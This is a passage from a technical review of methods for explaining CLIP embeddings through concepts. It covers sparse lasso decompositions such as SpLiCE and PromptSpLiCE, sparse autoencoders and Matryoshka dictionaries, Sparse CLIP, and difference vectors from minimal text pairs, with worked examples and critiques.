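$$c_j^\top(\tilde t-Cw)=\lambda\ \text{ if } w_j>0,\qquad c_j^\top(\tilde t-Cw)\le\lambda\ \text{ if } w_j=0$$

The vector in brackets is the remainder, the part of the embedding that the sum leaves out. A concept gets a positive weight only if its inner product with the remainder would exceed $\lambda$ if its weight were zero. If only one concept has a positive weight, that weight is its cosine with $\tilde t$ minus $\lambda$. At $\lambda=0.25$, a text gets an empty explanation if no word has a cosine above 0.25 with its centred embedding.

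Bhalla and colleagues mostly set $\lambda$ to 0.2–0.3, which gives 5–20 concepts per picture. They want short lists because earlier studies found that people best understand explanations with fewer than 32 concepts and describe a thing with at most about 20 properties.

The method excludes negative weights because it's unclear what they would mean. Some concepts, such as "tiger", have no opposite. Even when a concept has one, as "hot" does, the two embeddings aren't opposite, and the average cosine between antonyms is slightly positive even after centring. Subtracting half of "hot" from an embedding would therefore move it slightly away from "cold" as well. In an experiment that allowed negative weights, the sums came slightly closer to the embeddings, but the selected concepts matched human captions less well.

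Centring adds a term for the mean to the breakdown of CLIP's score. With the remainder $r=\tilde t-Cw$ and an image embedding $v$,

$$v^\top t=v^\top\mu+\rho\sum_j w_j\,v^\top c_j+\rho\,v^\top r$$

The term $v^\top\mu$ is the same for every text, so it cancels when CLIP compares two texts. Step 2 records the length $\rho$ because it does not cancel.

### A worked decomposition

For example, a vocabulary might contain three concepts, "fruit" (1, 0, 0), "metal" (0, 1, 0) and "yellow" (0, 0, 1). Suppose a caption's centred embedding is (0.8, 0, 0.6) and $\lambda$ is 0.1. Because the concepts are orthogonal, we can find each weight by subtracting $\lambda$ from the concept's cosine with the embedding and replacing any negative result with zero. "Fruit" gets 0.7, "metal" 0 and "yellow" 0.5.

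If we add "lemon" to the vocabulary, with the vector (0.8, 0, 0.6), the old weights are no longer optimal. They leave a remainder of (0.1, 0, 0.1), whose inner product with "lemon" is 0.14, which exceeds $\lambda$. The new solution is "lemon" alone, with a weight of 0.9. Its remainder is (0.08, 0, 0.06), which has inner products of 0.08 with "fruit" and 0.06 with "yellow". Both are below $\lambda = 0.1$, so both words have a weight of zero.

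| Vocabulary | Weights | Error term | Penalty | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three concepts | fruit 0.7, yellow 0.5 | 0.010 | 0.120 | 0.130 |
| With "lemon" added | lemon 0.9 | 0.005 | 0.090 | 0.095 |

The two explanations of the same embedding have no word in common, but neither is wrong. The lasso selects "lemon" because one vector pointing straight at the target needs less total weight than two that point to either side of it.

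Real decompositions show the same effect. Nouns are by far the most common concepts in SpLiCE's explanations of several picture collections, and Bhalla and colleagues suggest that nouns take the place of adjectives, as "lemon" does for "yellow" and "fruit". *ConceptBasis* gives examples in which a general term has zero weight: "animal" for a tiger, "fruit" for a strawberry and "edible" for a tortilla. The largest weights for the tiger included "tiger", "snowy", "threatened" and "wildlife".

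This makes individual weights poor detectors. Across 174 concepts, SpLiCE's weight for a concept separated pictures with the concept from pictures without it with an average AUROC of 0.536, where guessing gives 0.5. Directions calculated as the difference between the two groups' average embeddings reached 0.907. Those directions used labels and came from a different encoder with a trained layer on top, which explains part of the gap.

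### How much of CLIP's behaviour the sums preserve

One can test the whole sum by substituting it for the original embedding and repeating zero-shot classification. Using 20–35 concepts per picture, Bhalla and colleagues measured 66% accuracy on the scene dataset SUN397, compared with 67% for CLIP. Accuracy fell more on two object-photo datasets, from 90% to 86% on Caltech101 and from 92% to 83% on VOC 2007. With 512 concepts, as many as the embedding has dimensions, SpLiCE matched CLIP on ImageNet.

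ImageNet is harder to classify with short concept lists. *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* (Peirone, Pistilli et al., 2026) reports 42.9% for SpLiCE and 61.9% for CLIP. SpLiCE scores 51.3% for preserving CLIP's own predictions. These results fit SpLiCE's large shortfall in the comparison with EZPC.

Bhalla and colleagues also decomposed embeddings with 15,000 random vectors in place of words. The cosine similarity between the sum and the original embedding was often about the same as with real words, but zero-shot accuracy was much worse. They conclude that CLIP's embeddings contain a good deal of non-semantic "noise", which words can't reproduce. That is possible, but the part that words miss could also contain meaning that no list of short phrases expresses, such as which colour belongs to which object. Classifying pictures by their main object would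 not reveal this loss.

The lists match human descriptions fairly well. The semantic relevance score compares the selected concepts with the words of captions people wrote for the same picture. *The Hyperspherical Geometry of CLIP Latent Space* (2026) reports scores of 0.585 for SpLiCE and 0.673 for its own method. That method describes each picture as a mixture of a few learned prototypes and takes less than a tenth of the time. The paper attributes the difference in scores to the broad or loosely related concepts that sparse sums over large vocabularies often produce.

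### PromptSpLiCE: comparing embeddings before and after training

*What Does Prompt Learning Change?* (Kamiya, Kera and Kawamoto, 2026) is the main study of texts. It examines prompt learning, which adapts CLIP to a task without changing either encoder. The best-known version, CoOp, starts from "A photo of a {class}" and trains the vectors of the opening words on labelled pictures. The learned prompt usually classifies better, but it no longer corresponds to any sentence, so nobody can tell what the training changed by reading it.

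PromptSpLiCE, the method of Kamiya and colleagues, decomposes each class's text embedding before and after training and compares the weights. They used the ResNet-50 version of CLIP and a vocabulary of the 10,000 most frequent words in LAION-400M captions. They trained CoOp on 16 pictures per class for each of 11 datasets, then counted how the ten highest-ranked words changed:

| Dataset | Stay in the top 10 | Fall from the top 10 to below rank 100 | Rise from below rank 100 to the top 10 |
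|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 0.3 | 9.2 | 9.4 |
| DTD (textures) | 0.8 | 8.3 | 8.5 |
| ImageNet | 1.9 | 6.2 | 6.9 |
| StanfordCars (car models) | 2.5 | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| OxfordPets (cat and dog breeds) | 3.1 | 4.7 | 4.5 |
| Average of all 11 | 1.6 | 6.8 | 6.8 |

Before training, the top ten words for EuroSAT's class "Annual Crop Land" included "farmland" and "crops". After training, both were below rank 100, and "defend" and the baseball term "baseman" had entered the top ten. Other classes kept their most obvious words. "Fiat" and "convertible" stayed near the top for "2012 FIAT 500 Convertible", although "poles" and "typewriter" moved up. For the action "Bench Press", "lifting" and "bench" stayed, "press" and "pressing" fell, and "moroccan" was among the words that rose.

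"Baseman" also rose for the texture "lined", in a dataset unrelated to crops. CoOp learned its prompts separately on the two datasets, so the word is unlikely to reflect what either set of pictures shows. Perhaps learned prompts drift away from the region where ordinary text lies, and "baseman" happens to point in the direction of the drift. The initial explanation of "lined" also contained "photo", which presumably came from the template.

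#### Profile change and accuracy

To measure the total change, Kamiya and colleagues scaled each set of weights to sum to one and calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how different two distributions are. Datasets with a larger average change tended to gain more accuracy from training (correlation 0.64, $p=0.035$).

They rightly call this result exploratory, since it rests on only 11 points, one of which is EuroSAT, where accuracy rose by 60.3 percentage points. The correlation also doesn't show that the change in concepts produced the gain. Training that moves an embedding further will tend to change both its concept weights and the accuracy more, whatever the words mean. Comparing this correlation with the one between distance moved and accuracy gain would show whether the concepts add anything.

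Kamiya and colleagues do offer a geometric reason why unfamiliar words might rise. Consider a picture $v$ whose cosine with the prompt $t$ is $s$. Adding a little of concept $c_j$ to the prompt changes that cosine in proportion to

$$v^\top c_j-s\,(t^\top c_j)$$

The subtraction arises because CLIP rescales the prompt to length one, so adding more of what the prompt already contains barely changes its direction. Suppose $s$ is 0.2 and two concepts each have an inner product of 0.2 with the picture. The expression is 0.02 for a concept whose inner product with the prompt is 0.9, and 0.18 for one whose inner product with the prompt is 0.1. Training can therefore gain more from directions that fit the picture but are new to the prompt. However, CoOp adjusts the prompt's input vectors, not these weights, and the argument would explain "baseman" only if that word's vector fits satellite pictures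 of crops.

### Correlated words and unstable rankings

Some of the turnover may come from the decomposition itself. Kamiya and colleagues note that correlated words can replace one another in a lasso solution, so a word can drop out even though the embedding still contains its concept. In their results for the flower "moon orchid", "orchids" stayed near the top while "orchid" fell, a difference that training on photographs is unlikely to have caused.

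The optimality conditions show how this happens. Let two concepts $a$ and $b$ have a cosine of $\kappa$ with each other, and suppose that both get positive weights and no other concept does. Subtracting one condition from the other gives

$$w_a-w_b=\frac{a^\top\tilde t-b^\top\tilde t}{1-\kappa}$$

If $\kappa$ is 0.9, the denominator is 0.1, so any small difference between the two words' cosines with the embedding becomes ten times as large in the weights. With $\lambda=0.1$ and two words such as "store" and "shops", the weights would be:

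| Cosine of "store" with the embedding | Cosine of "shops" with the embedding | Weight of "store" | Weight of "shops" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0 |
| 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 0.57 | 0.63 | 0 | 0.53 |

The first and last rows can describe two embeddings whose cosine similarity is 0.96. Their explanations would share no words, so an analyst comparing them would report that one concept had vanished and another had appeared. The plain cosines between the words and the texts would show that both words fit both texts about equally well.

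Despite this sensitivity, running the lasso again on the same embedding usually gives the same list. Tibshirani proves that the lasso has a single solution as long as the concept vectors are in "general position", which rules out exact coincidences between them. Exact duplicates are an exception. The original CLIP converts text to lower case, so "Turkey" and "turkey" have the same embedding, and any division of the weight between them is equally good. In ordinary cases, the list can change when the analyst changes the embedding, the template or the vocabulary.

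Statisticians have long studied this weakness. *A Stable Lasso* (Nouraie, Zhu and Muller, 2025) reviews results showing that the lasso may fail to separate a relevant variable from an irrelevant one correlated with it, however much data there is. A common remedy, stability selection, repeats the analysis on random subsamples and keeps the variables selected often. But *Cluster Stability Selection* (2022) proves that the lasso tends to choose only one variable from a highly correlated group, which leads to "vote splitting". An analyst who decomposed 80 differently worded prompts for a video shop might find "store" in 30 lists, "shops" in 25 and "retailer" in another 25. Each would rank below a word found in 40 lists, although every list names a shop. Counting related words as a group avoids this problem.

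Nouraie and colleagues instead propose ranking the variables by a method that allows for correlation, then penalising the highest-ranked ones less. The selection becomes more repeatable, but its accuracy depends on the initial ranking. In a concept explanation, this would help ensure that the same synonym appears each time, but it would not show that this synonym describes the embedding better than the others do.

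Peirone and colleagues train a single mapping from visual embeddings to concept weights, called GRACE, instead of solving a separate problem for each embedding. The loss includes a term that favours similar weights for inputs of the same category. They predicted the general activity in a video, such as cooking or sports, from the concept weights alone. The classifier used about 633 concepts with SpLiCE and 28 with GRACE, so SpLiCE apparently spreads the same meaning over many words. However, SpLiCE's weights gave better predictions, with a mean average precision of 86.1 against 73.3 for GRACE.

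A smaller vocabulary also has fewer concepts that can substitute for one another. Peirone and colleagues reduced 2,139 concepts to 343 that retained 90% of the variation among the concept vectors. With this smaller set, the correlation between GRACE's similarity scores for pairs of videos and human judgements fell from 0.56 to 0.51.

A control experiment could show how much of the turnover in PromptSpLiCE is real, which none of these remedies does. It would move each initial embedding the same distance as CoOp did, but in a random direction, and count how many of the top ten words stay in the top ten. If about 1.6 did, the count would carry no information about prompt learning. A milder test would replace "A photo of a" with "A picture of a" to measure how much the ranking changes when the meaning hardly does.

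### Good reconstruction and the top ten words

Kamiya and colleagues report that their sums have a cosine of 0.98 with the learned prompts' embeddings, but this figure is for the complete sums, which contain about 450 words each because $\lambda$ was only 0.01. This CLIP model's embeddings have 1,024 numbers, so a complete explanation has nearly half as many words as the embedding has numbers. Kamiya and colleagues describe the ten words they display as illustrative and did not measure how close those ten alone come to the embedding.

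The 0.98 is also higher because the mean $\mu$ is added back before the comparison. With no concepts in the sum, the score would be the cosine between the embedding and the mean, which would be about 0.55 for the MSCOCO captions whose average cosine with each other was 0.3. Comparing $Cw$ with the centred embedding $\tilde t$ removes this advantage.

Even a nearly perfect cosine for a short list wouldn't show that its words are the right ones. In the worked example, "fruit" and "yellow" together have a cosine of 0.9997 with the embedding, and "lemon" alone has 1. SpLiCE's tests showed that random vectors can do about as well as real words by this measure.

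Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, found a trade-off between how accurately a list of words rebuilds a direction in CLIP's image encoder and how coherent the list is. They decomposed directions into words by several methods and had a language model rate how well the words in each list fitted together. A greedy method, which repeatedly adds the concept closest to the part of the direction not yet accounted for, rebuilt the directions well but often chose unrelated words, even in lists of five. Listing the words most similar to each direction gave coherent lists that rebuilt the directions poorly, and longer lists hardly helped.

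Their own method, COMP, gives higher scores to candidates that resemble the words already chosen, and is a compromise between the two. One direction came out as "pink red", "red telephone", "scarlet reds" and similar phrases. Scoring similar words higher makes a list easier to read, but it would also make the explanation of a muddled embedding look coherent. For a learned prompt, the odd words may be the evidence that something unusual has happened.

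Before relying on a particular word, an analyst can remove it from the vocabulary and solve for the sparse sum again. If the explanation changes from "lemon" to "fruit" and "yellow" at almost the same cosine, the embedding supports the meaning the two explanations share, and the choice of "lemon" came from the vocabulary. If the cosine drops sharply, no combination of the remaining words can replace the one removed.

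## Learning the concepts from data instead of naming them first

An explanation built from a fixed vocabulary leaves out any recurring property that has no short name. The alternative is to find directions that recur across many embeddings, then look for words to describe them. This can go wrong if a direction is an artefact of the method, or if a good direction gets a bad name.

### How a sparse autoencoder learns directions

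A sparse autoencoder has an encoder, which turns an embedding $t$ into a long list of activations $z$, and a decoder, which rebuilds the embedding from that list. In the common TopK version,

$$z=\mathrm{TopK}\big(\max(0,\;W_{\text{enc}}(t-b)+b')\big),\qquad \hat t=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero. The learned offset $b$ serves roughly the same purpose as the mean in centring. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a learned direction, and researchers call the matching entry of $z$ a feature. Training adjusts all the weights to make $\lVert t-\hat t\rVert^2$ small over many embeddings, without using any words. Another version replaces TopK with a penalty on the sum of the activations, as in the lasso. This penalty makes the activations systematically too small.

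SpLiCE solves an optimisation problem for every text, while a trained encoder needs one matrix multiplication. But the encoder scores all the features at once, which can cause errors when features overlap. Suppose three features point along "fruit" (1, 0, 0), "yellow" (0, 0, 1) and "lemon" (0.8, 0, 0.6), and the encoder scores each by its inner product with the embedding. For the embedding (0.8, 0, 0.6), the scores are 0.8, 0.6 and 1. With $k=2$, the autoencoder keeps "lemon" and "fruit", and their weighted sum is (1.6, 0, 0.6), which counts the fruit twice. Training discourages such overlaps but can't rule them out. Matching pursuit avoids the error in this example by choosing features one at a time and subtracting each one's contribution before choosing the next, so nothing is left for "fruit" after "lemon" is subtracted.

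### The Matryoshka autoencoder

A small $k$ gives short explanations and large errors, and the best $k$ differs from text to text. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, train with several values at once. Their Matryoshka autoencoder, named after Russian nesting dolls, rebuilds each embedding from its 64 strongest features, then from 128, and so on up to all 6,144. The loss adds up the errors:

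$$L=\sum_{i}\alpha_i\,\lVert t-\hat t_{k_i}\rVert^2$$

The strongest 64 features must therefore give a usable approximation by themselves, and later ones refine it. The weights $\alpha_i$ are either all equal or decrease from 7 to 1, and the decreasing weights favour short lists.

The table compares autoencoders with 6,144 features, trained on CLIP embeddings of three million web pictures and tested on ImageNet. "Same class" is how often a classifier gives the rebuilt embedding the same label as the original. The last column counts the features whose names passed three tests.

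| Autoencoder | Activations at zero | Variance unexplained | Same class | Features with a valid name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, $k=64$ | 95.0% | 17.2% | 93.0% | 238 |
| TopK, $k=256$ | 90.0% | 1.1% | 98.7% | 134 |
| Penalty on activations | 64.9% | 0.4% | 99.4% | 29 |
| Matryoshka, falling weights | 82.9% | 0.7% | 98.7% | 140 |
| Matryoshka, equal weights | 74.8% | 0.2% | 99.5% | 125 |

The Matryoshka versions have low error and produce more zeros than the penalty does. But 82.9% zeros still leaves about 1,050 active features, more than the 768 numbers in this CLIP model's embeddings, so accurate reconstruction is no surprise. A larger dictionary can have a higher percentage of zeros and still have more active features. With 12,288 features, the version with falling weights had 88.4% zeros but about 1,425 active features.

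A reader will see only the strongest few features, so the error of a truncated list matters more than the error of the full list. The nested training of Matryoshka models helps here. When Zaigrajew and colleagues rebuilt embeddings from a growing number of features, TopK models stopped improving soon after the $k$ used in training. The Matryoshka models were slightly worse than the TopK model with $k=32$ at first, but soon became better as the number of features grew.

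#### The 120 or so verified concepts

Zaigrajew and colleagues name each feature after the closest word in a vocabulary, as *Discover-then-Name* does, but add three tests to reject poor matches. The cosine similarity between the word and the feature's direction must exceed 0.42, the best match must be at least twice as strong as the runner-up, and each feature may keep only one word. Of the 6,144 features, 140 passed in one Matryoshka model and 125 in the other, which is the basis for the paper's claim of "over 120" concepts. Larger dictionaries didn't increase these numbers. With 24,576 features, 121 and 98 passed.

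The numerical tests compare only words and directions. The evidence that a concept holds across pictures and texts comes from inspecting what activates it. For the feature named "smile", the pictures that activate it most strongly show smiles, and the captions that do so include "person with a lovely smile" and "man smiling to the camera".

The roughly 98% of features that fail the threshold may still be meaningful. The word list contains many near-duplicates, such as "blue", "blau" and "bleu", and Zaigrajew and colleagues say that the list prevents firm conclusions. The threshold also depends on how the word embeddings are prepared. When the researchers first subtracted the learned offset $b$, even the best cosines were only about 0.15–0.2, though over 95% of words kept the same best feature.

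### Features for pictures and features for texts

Most research on CLIP autoencoders is about pictures, so an analyst may be tempted to reuse a dictionary learned from pictures to explain texts. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, give reason for caution. They trained autoencoders on 600,000 embeddings of pictures and captions together, for CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and another model, AIMv2. For each feature they calculated a modality score,

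$$\frac{\bar z_{\text{image}}}{\bar z_{\text{image}}+\bar z_{\text{text}}}$$

where $\bar z$ is the feature's average activation. A score of 1 means that only pictures activate the feature, and 0 that only texts do. In all four models, most features were close to one extreme, and the features that did most of the reconstruction were almost all there.

Papadimitriou and colleagues tested whether these features merely record if the input was a picture by using each feature's direction to tell pictures from texts. Many directions did little better than chance, especially in CLIP and AIMv2. They attribute this to the selection step. A direction for "surfboard" may be neutral between pictures and texts, but if other features regularly outscore it on captions, TopK sets it to zero there and keeps it for pictures.

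In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) find a deeper cause, which is that the same concept has different directions in pictures and text. They trained separate autoencoders on pictures and captions, then looked for the feature that best picked out each of 65 object categories, such as elephants. The picture and text directions for the same category had an average cosine of only 0.49. The best single direction to represent both would lie halfway between them, and for two directions with cosine $\rho$ it would lose a share $(1-\rho)/2$ of each one's squared length, or about a quarter here. An autoencoder with room for two features reduces its error by learning one for each direction. The modality gap alone implies some difference between the directions, so the low cosine needn't mean that the two encoders have learned different concepts of an elephant.

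#### Is the split a property of CLIP?

In *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders*, Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026) argue that the split between picture and text features comes partly from the training objective. They prove that if a dictionary with entirely separate picture and text features exists, there is also one in which matching pairs share features. But their construction may add a direction for every pair in the data, so the proof doesn't show that a compact shared dictionary exists. To encourage sharing, they add a loss that is lower when a picture and its caption activate the same features, and they mask the same random features for both during training.

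To test the overlap, they classified ImageNet pictures by comparing each picture's features with those of each class name. Accuracy was 30.3% with a standard TopK autoencoder, 18.5% with a Matryoshka autoencoder and 37.3% with their method, compared with 68.6% for CLIP's own embeddings. So an autoencoder can rebuild embeddings almost perfectly and still represent a picture and its label with different features.

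*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) reports that matching pursuit yields more features shared between pictures and texts than standard autoencoders do. In *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings*, Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) use matching pursuit and add a very small reward for similar activations on matching pairs. In the resulting dictionaries, the shared features account for all of the alignment between pictures and texts, and removing the single-modality features closes the modality gap without harming performance. The reward did not produce shared features in artificial data that had no truly shared directions.

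When Lee and colleagues tried the same reward with TopK autoencoders, the share of pictures for which the right caption came first fell from 6.1% to 4.7%. They raised it to 16.0%, with no loss of reconstruction, by training two autoencoders and then pairing their features by how strongly they respond together to matching pictures and captions. The benefit Dhimoïla and colleagues found may therefore depend on matching pursuit. Together, these experiments show that the same embeddings permit quite different dictionaries, and that the finding that most features are single-modality reflects standard autoencoders at least as much as CLIP.

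#### Consequences for explaining a text

Directions learned from images can describe texts poorly, and naming the directions can hide this mismatch. Kaushik and colleagues asked which features made a classifier label a face as blonde. With a standard autoencoder, the names of the top features included "cactus", "polar bear" and "heron", while with their shared dictionary they were mostly phrases such as "blond girl" and "blonde woman". They attribute the unrelated names to the naming step, which compares a direction with text embeddings and so works badly for directions that are active only for images.

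A dictionary learned from pictures may also lack concepts that matter mainly in language. Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment*, sorted the coordinates of CLIP's embeddings by whether pictures or texts activated them more. One text-dominated coordinate responded to captions about cuddling and hugging, and another to strong emotion, with words like "terrifying". The pictures that activated the strong-emotion coordinate had no clear pattern. Deleting all 554 text-dominated coordinates lowered a text classifier's score by 3.0 percentage points, while deleting the same number of random coordinates lowered it by 2.0, so the text-dominated coordinates are modestly specialised for text.

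An analyst explaining texts should therefore train the autoencoder on texts. In Zaigrajew and colleagues' comparison of equally weighted Matryoshka models, the caption-trained model left 0.1% of the variance of captions unexplained, while the picture-trained model left 2.6%. The caption-trained model also transferred better, leaving 1.5% of the variance of pictures unexplained. If pictures would help a reader, Lee and colleagues' pairing can link a text feature to its picture counterpart without requiring them to share one direction.

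### Sparse CLIP

Qin and colleagues (January 2026) built sparsity into CLIP's training instead of analysing a finished model. In their Sparse CLIP, the final layer produces 55,296 numbers instead of 768, and a ReLU sets every negative number to zero. They train it only on CLIP's usual task of matching images with text, without a decoder or reconstruction loss.

A simple argument suggests why this gives sparse vectors. Two vectors without negative numbers can't have a cosine below zero, and their cosine is zero only if they share no active features. The loss pushes mismatched pairs apart, so it favours giving them different features. Qin and colleagues cite a proof that this kind of training is equivalent to non-negative matrix factorisation, an older way of splitting data into additive parts. In small trials, widening the layer improved accuracy only with the ReLU, and imposing sparsity from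 the start, by TopK or a penalty, worked much worse. The researchers control sparsity by capping the scale factor at 50 or 40 instead of CLIP's 100.

Most of the features respond to both pictures and texts, as measured by the same modality score on which ordinary autoencoder features fell at the extremes. Qin and colleagues can therefore name a feature by whichever of 98,619 words activate it most. The words and pictures mostly agree, but a name can still mislead. The feature for "British" responds to pictures of British currency, buildings and food, but the words that activate it most are mainly city names. Another feature combines dog roses with rose hips.

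| | Ordinary CLIP | Sparse, cap 50 | Sparse, cap 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active features | 100% | 0.66% | 0.47% |
| ImageNet | 78.0% | 77.1% | 77.0% |
| Average of six classification tests | 75.1% | 75.6% | 75.1% |
| Right picture first for a caption | 45.5% | 43.7% | 41.8% |
| Right caption first for a picture | 62.7% | 59.9% | 57.0% |

Sparsity thus barely reduces classification performance but lowers retrieval performance by two to six points. Qin and colleagues suspect that the sparse model focuses on the main subject of a picture, whereas retrieval captions usually mention several. If so, the loss falls on captions that describe more than one thing, whose embeddings are the hardest to explain. The wider layer also gives the image encoder 14% more parameters, and no experiment has yet separated their effect from that of sparsity.

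Even 0.66% of 55,296 features is about 365, so a reader still needs a shortened list. That list explains Sparse CLIP, not an existing CLIP model.

### Testing for structure and comparing dictionaries

If the same embeddings permit many dictionaries, an analyst needs evidence that a learned one reflects something in the data. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, start from the idea that noise looks the same from every direction, whereas concepts make some directions special. Their method uses the singular value decomposition, which finds the $k$ main directions of variation in a matrix $A$ of embeddings:

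$$A\approx UDV^\top=(UDR)(VR)^\top$$

The second equality holds for any rotation $R$, so we can't tell from reconstruction which axes are right. Zhao and colleagues choose the rotation with Varimax, a criterion that favours axes on which each picture has a few large coordinates and many near zero.

First, they test whether the choice of directions is meaningful. They rotate each embedding separately and at random, which destroys any preferred directions, and recalculate how sparse the coordinates can become. Repeating this gives the range of sparsity expected by chance. ImageNet embeddings were far outside that range. Embeddings of pure-noise images were well within it, with $p$-values of 0.62 and 0.81 on two statistics.

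A significant result shows that the embeddings as a whole have preferred directions, but it doesn't confirm any single direction or its name. One axis that Zhao and colleagues chose at random grouped pictures of screws, but its best-matching descriptions mentioned drumsticks, bassoon reeds, a pencil factory and a screwdriver set. The axes are also at right angles to each other, so there can't be more of them than the embedding has dimensions, whereas an autoencoder can learn more directions than that.

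Zhao and colleagues also prove that a fixed vocabulary causes unavoidable error if it can't express the true concepts. However, the theorem allows any weights, and 10,000 word vectors almost certainly span a 512-dimensional space, which would make the guaranteed error zero. The theorem is therefore informative only for small vocabularies. A large vocabulary can express every direction, but perhaps only through sums too long to read.

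Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, describe named and learned dictionaries in the same geometry. Both explain a vector by adding directions $d_j$ with weights that are never negative, so each can reach only the vectors in its cone:

$$\mathcal C=\Big\{\sum_j w_j d_j:\ w_j\ge 0\Big\}$$

Two dictionaries with the same cone can explain the same text differently. In the earlier example, "lemon" lies in the cone of "fruit" and "yellow", so adding "lemon" to the dictionary leaves the cone unchanged but changes the explanation completely. This counts against the view that the two approaches differ only in how they choose the cone, and that a learned dictionary has recovered a named concept if a few of its directions add up to it.

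Lying in the cone is an even weaker test for SpLiCE. Its centred word vectors add up to zero, so subtracting one is the same as adding all the others. Non-negative sums can therefore produce every vector that unrestricted sums can, and with 10,000 words that is probably the whole space.

Rocchi and colleagues confirmed that features able to rebuild concept directions don't necessarily predict when those concepts are active. They measured how well autoencoder features could rebuild human-labelled concept directions in a vision model trained on ImageNet. An untrained autoencoder with random directions covered 87% of the concept directions, while a trained one covered 17%. But the trained features predicted when the labelled concepts were active much better, explaining 71% of the variance compared with 32% for the random ones. The researchers therefore recommend using several measures together,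 and found the best compromise with about twice as many features as dimensions. They tested vision models without CLIP's text encoder, so this ratio is only a starting point for texts.

### Choosing a learned dictionary and spotting its faults

A learned dictionary is useful when an analyst has many texts but no adequate word list, for instance when studying what distinguishes the descriptions in a large specialist catalogue. It can reveal a recurring property that nobody thought to list, and features learned from texts can also be used to edit text embeddings. A fixed vocabulary is simpler and easier to check when the task is to explain a single caption, or to compare two captions using words that must mean the same thing in both explanations.

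The first test of a learned dictionary is to retrain it with another random seed and compare the features. Papadimitriou and colleagues did this for SigLIP 2, matched the features one to one and found an average similarity of 0.16 over all 4,096. The average was 0.92 for the 512 most active features, which accounted for about 99% of all activation. Rare features can be meaningful, and some responded to yaks or Valentine's Day hearts, but an explanation that relies on one may not hold after retraining.

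The search always returns the nearest word, so a feature usually appears to have a name even when no word fits it. Signs of a poor fit are a low cosine or several top words with nothing in common, like the drumsticks and bassoon reeds. The best remedy is to read the texts that activate the feature most. If they share a theme, the analyst can write a longer name. Otherwise, the feature probably mixes concepts and should be left out of the explanation.

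Two features that share the name "tree" may split the concept usefully, as *Discover-then-Name* found with Christmas trees and trees in fields, or they may be near-copies. Copies have similar directions and respond to the same texts, whereas the parts of a split concept respond to different ones. A concept can also be split between pictures and captions, in which case the two features never respond to the same input but do respond to the two halves of matching pairs. Papadimitriou and colleagues detect such links by multiplying how often two features respond to matching pairs by the cosine between their directions. Their picture feature for surfboards was linked to a cluster of caption features, so a correct match needn't be one to one.

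## Comparing texts that differ in one concept

A list of the concepts in a caption's embedding depends heavily on the vocabulary or dictionary. An easier question is what changes in the embedding when a single concept in the text changes. The analyst writes a minimal pair, two texts that differ only in that concept, and subtracts one embedding from the other, which cancels out whatever the texts share.

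### From minimal pairs to a direction

1. Write many pairs with different subjects. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) has a language model supply 100 subjects per concept and puts each into the template "a {subject} is {pole}", which gives pairs such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad".
2. Embed both texts of each pair $i$ and subtract: $d_i=t_i^{+}-t_i^{-}$.
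3. Measure the size of the change, either as the cosine between the two embeddings or as the length of $d_i$.
4. Average the difference vectors to get $\bar d=\frac1n\sum_i d_i$.
5. Test whether $\bar d$ also describes pairs that were not part of the average.

The template in step 1 comes from research on models that generate both text and images, but it also suits CLIP. The changed word comes last, so CLIP's mask keeps the two texts' vectors identical before that word.

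As with prompt templates, averaging shrinks whatever is specific to one text. If each $d_i$ has a part common to all pairs and an equally long, unrelated part specific to its subject, a single difference vector has a cosine of 0.71 with the common part, and an average over 100 pairs has a cosine of 0.995. The difference vector of a new pair still has its specific part, so its cosine with the average will be only about 0.7. That would be a good result, since two random directions in 512 dimensions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. A stricter baseline than random directions is the cosine between the new difference vector and the average direction for another concept.

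If every subject appears with both poles, $\bar d$ is the difference between the two poles' "ideal words", and the spread among the $d_i$ shows how much the concept's effect depends on its context.

### Does the direction carry over?

Cohen, Fetaya and Rosenfeld (2025), in *Can Modern Vision Models Understand the Difference*, collected about 1,200 pictures of real objects and look-alikes, such as toys, statues and drawings, in 16 categories. For each category, they subtracted the average image embedding of the real objects from that of the look-alikes. They then averaged these differences over 15 categories and used the resulting direction to classify pictures from the sixteenth, with 87.8% accuracy.

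Cohen and colleagues also tried pairs of texts. When CLIP chooses between "A photo of a real cat" and "An image of an object that looks like a cat", its answer depends only on the difference between the two text embeddings. The best pair of templates reached 81% accuracy, while a pair whose second text was "A photo of a cat pareidolia" (an object seen in a random pattern) reached 59%. The comparison favours the image direction, which came from labelled pictures and whose accuracy they report at the best of several thresholds. But adding the image direction to the text embeddings raised the best pair's accuracy to 89%, so the text difference seems to capture only part of what separates the two kinds of picture.

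An analyst without labelled pictures can check whether different models agree. In *Do Vision-Language Models Agree on the Affective Qualities of Shape?*, Bux, Rios and colleagues (2026) subtracted the embeddings of opposite adjectives in six models, including CLIP and SigLIP 2. They used each difference vector to rank 4,950 three-dimensional objects, shown in plain grey. The average rank correlation between models was 0.44 for geometric pairs such as "tall" and "short", and 0.36 for pairs about the impression a shape makes, such as "elegant" and "messy".

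For pairs that can't apply to a grey shape, such as "loud" and "quiet", the correlation was still 0.14. A difference vector ranks any set of pictures, whether or not the concept applies to them. The models partly agree even on these meaningless rankings, so an irrelevant pair is a useful control. Bux and colleagues point out that agreement between models doesn't show that people would rank the objects the same way.

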